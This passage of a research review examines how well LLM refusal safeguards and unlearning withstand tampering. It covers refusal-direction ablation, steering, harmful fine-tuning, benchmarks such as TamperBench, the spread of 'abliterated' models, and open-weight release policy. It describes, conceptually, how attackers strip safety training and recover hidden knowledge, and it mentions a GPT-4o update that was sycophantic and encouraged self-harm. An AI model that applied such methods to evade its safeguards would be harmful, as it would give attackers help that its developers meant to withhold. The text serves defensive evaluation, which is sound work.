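| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Booster | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
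| None | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

ART is the clearest example of protection that depends on the attack. It cuts harm from 0.80 to 0.16 under plain ablation, the attack used in its training, but harm is still 0.60 under the automated search. ReFAT barely helps even against plain ablation, and it makes forced openings work much better than on the undefended model.

Refusal aliases have the lowest harm under four of the five attacks, but only because the model is half broken. Asked how to make a replica document for a prank, one such model produced a repetitive document header. To stop a defence from winning this way, Brugere and colleagues combine the measures:

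score = (1 − average harm) × usefulness × (MMLU score / undefended MMLU score, at most 1)

For refusal aliases on Qwen2.5-7B this gives (1 − 0.063) × 0.527 × (0.663/0.782) ≈ 0.42, and for INSEP (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.87. The scores for all eight models are:

| Defence | Llama-3.2 1B | OLMo-2 1B | Gemma-2 2B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo-2 13B | Phi-4 14B | Qwen3 14B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
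| INSEP | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| ART | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Booster | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
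| ReFAT | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.23 | – | 0.57 | 0.38 |

Every defence except INSEP does worse than no defence on at least one model. The very low harm scores mostly occur because the model has become less useful. Latent adversarial training brought harm on Llama-3.2 1B down to 0.003, for example, but that model refused 86% of harmless requests. INSEP reduces usefulness much less. On Qwen2.5-7B, it raised needless refusals from about 5% to about 6% and left the MMLU score unchanged.

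INSEP's lead is probably real but somewhat inflated. Its designers chose its settings and training data using their own benchmark, while the rivals ran with their published settings. Running a defence without tuning it can make it look weak. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the harm scores with circuit breakers are almost identical to those of the undefended model, as if the training had hardly taken effect. When Brugere and colleagues trained 100 versions of each of five defences with different settings, the best rival, circuit breakers, rose from 0.46 to 0.76, still below INSEP's score of 0.78 when only its worst attack counts. INSEP also trains against forced openings, one of the five attacks, which no rival in the grid does in the same way.

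The bigger question is how INSEP would do against an attacker who knows about it. The attacks mostly estimate the refusal direction from the same public collections of prompts that INSEP trained on, although Brugere and colleagues report that it also held against a separate collection. They didn't test an attacker who optimises a direction on the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on ordinary models. Brugere and colleagues also expect that attacks able to find nonlinear signals will appear. The circuit-breaker results are a reason to also try directions from the undefended model, which anyone can download. INSEP gives essentially no protection against fine-tuning on harmful examples, which Brugere and colleagues treat as a separate threat.

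### Models that recover unaided

Some models resist steering without any special training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday things, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes stopped partway through, wrote that it had made a mistake, and started again on the right subject while still being steered. It restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies, and in 3.8% of replies the new attempt was better. For the four smaller models, that last figure was under 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 unsteered replies.

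Most restarts evidently happen because the model reads its own strange text, not because it senses interference with its activations. McKenzie and colleagues gave the steered model's off-topic openings to an unsteered copy to continue. The copy restarted more often than the steered model did, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering.

The model's behavior after the restart is harder to explain. The researchers scored how well steered continuations stayed on topic. The continuations scored 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after a passage of ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The higher score after a correction might mean that some of the resistance comes from inside the model, or a correction might just be an unusually strong hint about what to write next.

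Prompting and training can both make recovery more common. An instruction to get back on track after drifting raised the 70B model's rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction made it restart more often but didn't change the share of restarts that improved the answer. The model wasn't steered during this training, and training it under steering might have worked better.

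This recovery can't be relied on to protect refusal. McKenzie and colleagues didn't test steering towards harmful content, and there is good reason to expect less recovery there. When steering turns a probability lesson into a list of body positions, the text is obviously off topic. A steered model that answers a harmful request is doing what the user asked, so it has no such drift to detect. To recover, it would have to recognise that the text is harmful and then refuse, which is the behaviour the steering suppresses.

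Stronger resistance would also hinder people who steer models for good reasons, because the model can't distinguish their vectors from an attacker's. Activation capping, which kept models closer to the assistant character, might stop working, and so might the tests in which Anthropic suppresses a model's awareness of being tested. Training a model to undo every change to its activations would make an open-weight release safer in one respect, but it would also make the model harder to inspect and correct.

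### Attacks outside the training set, and larger models

Robustness depends heavily, but not completely, on the attack used in training. The best evidence for wider protection comes from DeepRefusal on Llama-3-8B. *Beyond Surface Alignment* attacked the defended model with directions built in three other ways, including two based on the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found. These attacks got the undefended model to comply with between 47% and 91% of requests, and the defended one with at most 1.3%. Similarly, INSEP kept harm at 0.17 on Qwen2.5-7B under an automated search that wasn't used in its training.

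Both cases fit the idea that a defence generalises when it forces the model to find other grounds for refusing, and fails when the model only learns to compensate for one missing vector. Nobody can yet predict which will happen. The same DeepRefusal recipe produced near-perfect results on Llama-3-8B and a 36.9% failure rate on Llama-2-7B. The INSEP comparison also omits both DeepRefusal and longer refusals, so the most successful methods have not been tested against the same attacks.

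A low average attack success rate can also mislead, because someone with their own copy of the model can retry at no risk. If each attempt at a request independently had a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model may refuse some requests every time, but a developer should want to know how many requests the model still refuses after repeated attacks.

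None of these studies trained a defence on a model with more than about 20 billion weights. INSEP's scores show no clear trend between 1 and 14 billion weights, which is mildly encouraging, but today's most capable models are far larger and usually reason at length before they answer. Their developers could train and test a defence on them now, since they have the weights and INSEP trains only a small add-on to an existing model. The main expense would be attacking the defended model thoroughly.

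## Do tamper-resistant safeguards withstand changes to activations and weights?

Most tamper-resistant safeguards don't withstand changes to activations and weights. In the broadest public comparison, fine-tuning made every defended model harmful again. A few training steps have often restored knowledge that researchers had supposedly removed. Models trained without the dangerous material hold up much better, although they can still use it if someone supplies it.

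The defences discussed so far try to keep a model refusing. A developer can also try to make the model unable to help, so that an attacker gains little by removing its refusals. Inability is harder to verify than refusal, which a tester can observe directly. A model that answers badly may lack the relevant knowledge, or it may have knowledge that the tester failed to bring out.

Fine-tuning is a harsher test of such a model than steering, because fine-tuning can add knowledge, while steering can only use what the model already knows. Researchers usually measure resistance to fine-tuning in *steps*, each of which is a single update to the weights, computed from a small batch of examples.

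### Training against simulated fine-tuning

An early and influential attempt was tampering attack resistance (TAR), from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, the procedure repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. With θ for the weights, the objective is

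min over θ of [ a × average over simulated attacks of L(attack(θ)) + b × loss on ordinary material ]

L is low when the attacked copy still does badly on dangerous material, and a and b set the balance between safety and usefulness.

The results depend heavily on how L defines "badly". Tamirisa and colleagues did better by rewarding predictions spread evenly over many tokens than by making the attacked copy's prediction errors as large as possible. Models trained to maximize errors made enormous ones for the first few steps of an attack, but then the attacker recovered. Rewarding evenly spread predictions eventually produced a safeguard that held up along the whole simulated attack.

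TAR was tested on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing gets 25% of them right. The table gives the biology results for Llama-3-8B. RMU is an older method that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text.

| | Biology questions, before attack | Biology questions, average after 26 attacks | Other subjects, before attack |
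|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

RMU's protection nearly vanished under fine-tuning and TAR's mostly survived. But an average over attacks is the wrong number to look at. If 22 of the 26 attacks had achieved nothing and the other four had restored the undefended score, the average would be

(22 × 28.1 + 4 × 70.5) / 26 ≈ 34.6%

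which is almost what the table shows. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and Tamirisa and colleagues do report that TAR was weaker against some of them, including some that train a small add-on instead of all the weights.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusal. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

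Later tests found a bigger problem with TAR. It had badly damaged the model's ability to converse, and breaking a model is an easy way to make it resist tampering. When Che and colleagues attacked TAR models, the best attack raised the biology score only from 28% to 36%, consistent with the original paper. But the TAR model scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.8 for the undefended model. Tamirisa and colleagues' main results had measured this version's general ability with multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer even if it can't write a coherent paragraph.

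Other researchers have since been wary of TAR. One team left it out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to train, and cited two studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly. One of those studies, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), warns against relying too much on current safeguards of this type.

### Unlearning that only hides knowledge

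*Unlearning* means training a finished model further so that it loses particular knowledge and keeps the rest. RMU is one such method, and developers can use circuit breakers for the same purpose. Che and colleagues applied eight methods to Llama-3-8B to remove the biology knowledge that WMDP tests. They rated each result by

score = (fall in WMDP − fall in usefulness) / (original WMDP − 25%)

so that 1 means perfect removal at no cost. Circuit breakers cut the WMDP score by 44 points and usefulness by 1, which gives (44 − 1) / 45 ≈ 0.96. TAR cut them by 42 and 38, which gives 0.09.

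They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The table shows the original model and five of the eight methods. ELM is a method meant to erase a model's knowledge of a concept.

| | WMDP biology, before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
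| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the knowledge that the circuit-breaker model appeared to have lost when tested only with prompts. No fine-tuning attack in the study used more than 16 steps, and for six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by over 25 points.

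The attacked models probably didn't learn the biology afresh, although some of the fine-tuning used biology papers. The examples seem too few to teach a model so much, and there is more direct evidence. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the hazardous capabilities from models treated with RMU, using two methods that teach no biology: slight fine-tuning on unrelated material and removing certain directions from the activations. The knowledge must therefore still have been in the weights after RMU.

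Steering doesn't always recover unlearned information, though. *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (2024) reports good recovery of a broad subject, the world of the Harry Potter books, but worse results for narrower facts. The paper's explanation is that a broad subject has many connected concepts through which steering can reach the missing ones. If that is right, steering might miss an isolated fact that fine-tuning could still recover, so a failed steering attack is poor evidence that the model no longer contains the fact.

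Sixteen steps is at the low end of what attackers need. Inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. The best defences withstand only several hundred when others test them, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review cited in *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain and colleagues, 2026).

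### What the two kinds of tampering predict

Che and colleagues also asked whether developers can use tampering to anticipate the risk from prompts that nobody has thought of yet. This matters even for closed models, which users can't tamper with. They compared how well each attack worked across 65 models, most of them snapshots taken at different points during unlearning.

Models that revealed more knowledge when their activations were altered also tended to reveal more under prompt attacks, which made activation attacks useful predictors. Harmful fine-tuning predicted the models' ranking less well, but it gave a conservative upper estimate of how much prompt attacks could recover. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks.

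It makes sense that fine-tuning would match or beat prompt attacks, because it can undo the suppression that a prompt has to work around, but this isn't guaranteed. The UK AI Security Institute ran prompt attacks kept secret from the researchers building the defences, and fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 models. The correlations were weaker for these secret attacks, and Che and colleagues name only pruning (deleting less important weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text as still tracking them.

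All 65 models descend from Llama-3-8B, and 64 of them come from eight methods with eight snapshots each, so the evidence is closer to eight independent tests than to 65. The gain in prediction was also modest. With four attacks as predictors, including tampering raised the correlation with the worst prompt attack from 0.77 to 0.83, or from about 59% of the variation explained to 69%. A parallel experiment on refusal had only nine models, too few to establish a reliable correlation between tampering and prompt attacks.

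So a developer has reason to use both activation attacks for a quick warning and fine-tuning to estimate the worst case.

### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, a benchmark that tests refusal, because defence papers rarely use the same tests. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. Five are defended versions of Llama-3-8B, including published models with ReFAT, circuit breakers, TAR and latent adversarial training. Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model, and the ninth disturbs its internal representations. For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 variations of the attack and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth.

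No defence held against every attack, and the most damaging attack on each model scored above 0.74 on a harm scale from 0 to 1 that rewards replies for being compliant, specific and convincing. Ordinary Llama-3-8B and the version defended with CRL, an extension of circuit breakers, both averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks. CRL did help against fine-tuning on harmless data, where the harm score fell from 0.35 to 0.26. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

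The activation attack that disturbed internal representations raised harm much less than fine-tuning did in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The suite of nine attacks doesn't include ablating the refusal direction, however, so these results don't contradict the earlier evidence on steering. They also aren't a fair test of ReFAT, which is meant to resist ablation.

Hossain and colleagues then trained seven defences themselves, on three models each, and most made almost no difference. Booster on Qwen3-8B gave the most telling result, because it would have looked excellent if tested only against a weak attack. It cut harm from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weak fine-tuning attack for which its settings had been tuned. Against the full-strength version, harm was at least 0.82.

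The harm score shows whether a model has stopped refusing, but it is a poor measure of the second aim, making a model unable to help. Two of the defences damaged the Llama models so badly that their MMLU-Pro scores fell below 10%, roughly the level of guessing, yet after the attacks these models still averaged at least 0.70 for harm. Presumably they wrote confident, specific instructions that were wrong.

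In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no more resistant to tampering. The same type of harmful fine-tuning brought Llama-3-70B to 0.93 and the 8B version to 0.83.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Steering cannot uncover knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well this holds by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text without documents related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and for part of the data a small classifier then restored those it classified as harmless. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

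The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They did no better than chance on WMDP biology questions that made them judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. They resisted fine-tuning on related biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after pretraining.

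Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly restored knowledge that circuit breakers had suppressed, but restored none in the filtered models. This is good evidence that filtering had left little to recover.

The results for altered activations are less clear. O'Brien and colleagues optimised a change to the filtered models' activations to make them answer correctly. It worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the models had to judge each answer separately. They suspect that the change taught the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. For example, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on the full set of biology questions. But they had already dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, so the filtered models may instead have picked up enough biology elsewhere to recognise some correct answers.

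Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when given a passage that contained the answer. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a capable model can likewise regain unlearned knowledge from its prompt. Adding circuit breakers to a filtered model made it worse at using such passages, but fine-tuning combined with the passages defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who has found the right document can also read it. How much the model adds then depends on how well it reasons about what it reads, and these small models are a poor guide to that.

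### When filtering does little

Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that filtering a whole scientific field out of training data can give lasting protection, but that filtering out toxic text, or examples of compliance with harmful requests, does not. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas being rude or agreeing to a request takes no special knowledge. In the steering experiments on character, vectors changed dispositions far more easily than they produced facts, which fits this explanation well.

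The amount of filtering matters too. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. This isn't surprising. If a fact appears in ten documents and each has an even chance of being dropped, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

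OpenAI also used a separate filter for hazardous biology, and this comparison doesn't show what that filter achieved.

Hacking may be a harder case than biology. Casper and colleagues list it as an open question for filtering, because attacking a computer system takes many of the same skills as defending one. Hacking also draws on general skill at programming and working through long problems, which developers have good reason to keep in a model.

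### Testing what is left when the safeguards are gone

For gpt-oss, OpenAI instead assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning tools, first to stop it refusing and then to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking.

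Fine-tuning reduced refusals to nearly zero without a loss of general ability. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, so its score did not show whether it lacked the knowledge. After fine-tuning, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Overall, it did about as well on biology as OpenAI's o3 or somewhat worse. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking. The model had not refused the hacking tasks even before fine-tuning, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too early. None of the models tested could complete an attack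 on a simulated network without hints. An internal safety group at OpenAI reviewed the work and agreed that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology or hacking.

This is the most realistic of the tests described here, because a well-equipped team tried to cause the failure and measured what the model could then do. But Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data and didn't try putting the filtered biology documents back, so their results may understate how dangerous gpt-oss could become. They also compared their fine-tuned model with rival open-weight models that they had not fine-tuned, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was.

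### What a credible claim has to test

A developer who calls a model tamper-resistant should say whether the model keeps refusing or lacks the ability to help, because evidence for one claim gives almost no support to the other. A claim about ability needs to be tested with open-ended questions scored for correctness. Multiple-choice scores can rise through tricks rather than knowledge, and harm scores can be high for answers that sound confident but are nonsense.

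Tests of tamper-resistant safeguards have to include changes to activations as well as fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, argues that resistance to fine-tuning alone is too narrow a standard, because people who run their own copy of a model can change prompts or internal representations with much less effort. Kuo and colleagues likewise found simple attacks that weaken defences designed against fine-tuning. INSEP had the opposite weakness, resisting ablation but not fine-tuning. Testers should also try fine-tuning on harmless data, which is the easiest way to find out whether knowledge is hidden rather than removed. They should combine attacks too, as in the experiment that paired fine-tuning with supplied documents.

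*TamperTest*, another testing framework, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning, because testing only at the start and the end can miss a failure. For example, a model might give accurate harmful answers after 300 steps but produce gibberish by step 1,000. A tester who looked only at the start and the end would record a success for the defence, but an attacker would stop at step 300.

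Even a well-measured number of steps needs translating into what an attack would cost:

cost of attack = cost of data + steps × cost per step

A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues report that the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the estimate is plausible. An attacker could double the number of steps for another $200. Data is the larger expense. Creating the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think that good data on truly dangerous subjects would be harder to get. That barrier disappears once someone publishes a suitable dataset or a fine-tuned copy of the model. The cost of attacking a larger model is unknown. Each step would cost more, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how many steps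 an attacker would need.

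## What does this mean for releasing open-weight models?

A developer who publishes a model's weights should expect someone to share a version that no longer refuses harmful requests, possibly within days. Safety training still reduces misuse by people who run the original model, but it is a poor reason to think a release is safe, because the people most determined to do harm are the most likely to remove it.

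### What a developer gives up with the weights

Someone who downloads a model can steer it to suppress its refusals, and can also run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer can't recall the downloaded copies if a problem emerges. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that for downloaded copies of its larger gpt-oss model, which had more than 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

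A crude way to compare the two cases is

total harm = harm per month × months the flaw remains usable

Suppose a flaw does the same harm per month in a hosted model as in a published one, and the developer takes a month to find and fix it in the hosted model. If people keep using the published model for two years, its flaw does 24 times as much harm. This overstates the difference somewhat, because users move on to better models and defenders adapt. But a published model that could help with an attack at release can still help with it two years later.

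Anyone can make a steering effect permanent by editing a model's weights, and then share the edited copy. Many people fine-tune the models they download, so it matters whether such an edit survives further training. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, tested this on five models with 3 to 14 billion weights. One edit suppressed refusal and another shortened replies. Ordinary fine-tuning left the new behaviour in place unless the training data contradicted it, in which case the old behaviour partly came back.

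In both cases, fine-tuning restored less than 2% of what the edit had altered, even where the model had largely returned to its old behaviour. The paper's interpretation is that the model develops other pathways that bypass the edit. A company that builds a product on a refusal-suppressed model could therefore train it on thousands of customer emails and still have a model that rarely refuses, because the emails don't train it to refuse. Training on refusals would probably help, but the company would first have to know that refusals were missing.

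### Refusal-free models in circulation

People who want a model that doesn't refuse requests can usually download one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 model repositories on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, and found a growing number of models that people had modified to get around their safeguards. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

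That count relies on uploaders' labels, so it misses modified models that nobody labelled. It also probably includes many copies of the same model in different file formats. The count is small next to the whole site, which had over 200,000 text-generation models a year earlier, but anyone who wants a modified model needs only one good copy of a capable one.

Removing refusals has also become easier. Public radio station WYSU reported in May 2026 that the process used to take time and deep expertise but had become much more accessible in recent months. Newer safety training hasn't reliably offset this. Young (November 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that refusals were not consistently harder to remove from the newer ones.

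The clearest case so far is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai. On 14 August 2026 the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking …*, 2026). On 31 August, three days after Z.ai was due to release the weights with the strengthened safeguards, a Palo Alto startup named Abliteration launched a version with the refusals removed.

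*While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes the company's offer of a model whose refusals it had removed by editing the weights. The company said the model's reasoning and coding abilities were unchanged. Arditi and colleagues' tests on older models suggest roughly the same result, but the claim comes from the company selling the model. The company kept some limits, telling Wright that its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

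TechCrunch also reported that customers can use the model through a web browser, according to SC Media's summary, *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, so they don't need to own suitable hardware or know about model weights. A co-founder defended the service as a way for security teams to imitate attackers and so "move as fast as possible". In October the company added a cheaper version. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘ at the Worst Possible Time* (Wright, 2026) points out that two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites, were disclosed the same week.

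Removing GLM-5.3's refusals may have made little difference, because they were weak to begin with. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model for Anthropic and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Stokel-Walker reports that, with the restrictions removed, GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in another of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, but the result is not surprising given the steering experiments.

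### Whom refusal training still stops

Most people who use an open model run the published version or use it through an app, without altering it. Some of them will ask for something harmful out of curiosity, anger or carelessness, and a refusal often stops them. Refusals also protect businesses whose chatbots receive requests they never planned for. With millions of downloads a month, even a modest reduction in this kind of misuse is worthwhile.

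Alan Woodward, a security researcher quoted by Stokel-Walker, grants that criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the altered models to everyone. That seems right, because refusal training used to stop anyone who lacked the skill to undo it. Once people can download an altered copy or use one in a browser, the training stops only those who don't look for one.

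*Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, distinguishes a model's capabilities, which limit how much it could help an attacker, from its guardrails, which determine how much of that help it gives. The commentary concludes that guardrails can probably be removed from all open-weight models. If so, releasing a model's weights effectively gives attackers access to all the help it is capable of providing.

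A developer can ask whether it would release the weights of the same model without any safety training. If it would, refusals are a useful extra. If it wouldn't, adding refusals shouldn't change that decision. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data might change it, since that reduces what the model can do. A safeguard that survives both steering and fine-tuning might too, if someone can build one.

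This standard is stricter than the one most developers have applied in public. To adopt it, a developer only has to assume that some users are malicious and can get an altered copy of the model, which was true of GLM-5.3 almost immediately. This responds to a possible objection, that the standard treats every user as the worst one.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The stakes depend on how capable open models are. Two government bodies compared Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, with earlier closed models: the UK AI Security Institute in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

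| Tester and test | Open model | Closed model it roughly matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

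In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on hacking, so the gap seems to be narrowing. It was larger on the network attack, the more realistic test, which involves 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

The open models were also cheaper. One long run on the simulated networks cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but someone with a private copy can at least keep trying without losing an account.

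Refusals got in the testers' way very little. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes turned down a hacking task, and AISI simply asked again.

The table doesn't cover the larger jump that closed models made in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models would repeat it. GLM-5.3 partly did. Fasano and colleagues compare its ability to build complete attacks with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. That comparison would again put the gap at four or five months. The security firm Irregular got a more mixed result, described in AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it still trailed the leading models.

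Anthropic at first restricted Mythos Preview to selected security teams, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The gap before a comparable open model appears gives defenders time to fix such flaws and users time to install the fixes. If the gap falls from eight months to four, they have half as long to do this.

### Benefits, and risk compared with what?

One can accept these risks and still argue for openness. AISI, which spends much of its time on the risks, also lists many benefits. Organisations can run an open model privately, so none of their data goes to the company that made it. They can adapt it to a particular task and pay only for computing. Nobody else can change or withdraw their copy, which might matter most to a hospital that has spent a year checking a system.

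Releasing weights also spreads power over the technology more widely and lets outsiders do safety research. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. Most of what people outside the companies know about steering comes from open weights. Without them, Arditi and colleagues could not have shown how fragile refusal is, and the researchers now trying to make it more robust would have had few models to work with.

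The economic evidence is more limited. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites one estimate that open science generates €65–95 billion a year for the EU and another that open-source software contributes about 2.2% of national income. The paper acknowledges that these are analogies. Few studies have directly measured the benefits of advanced open models.

Defenders of openness usually also argue that a release should be judged by how much it increases risk over what is already available. If an attacker can get the same help from last month's open model, this month's adds little risk. The argument is sensible, but much depends on the baseline. A new model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine and a textbook, but almost none compared with the best refusal-free model already in circulation.

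The second baseline is more realistic for any single release, but if every developer uses it, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose the rule allows a release if it raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than 2 percentage points over the best open model available. Ten successive releases could then raise the chance by 20 points without anyone breaking the rule. A limit on the total increase would prevent this, but someone would have to set it and decide which developer has to stop first.

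Withholding a model can still reduce harm even if, as some argue, a rival will publish something similar. If the rival would do so in four months, the release brings the danger forward by four months rather than creating it. That makes the harm attributable to the release smaller but not zero, because defenders need those months.

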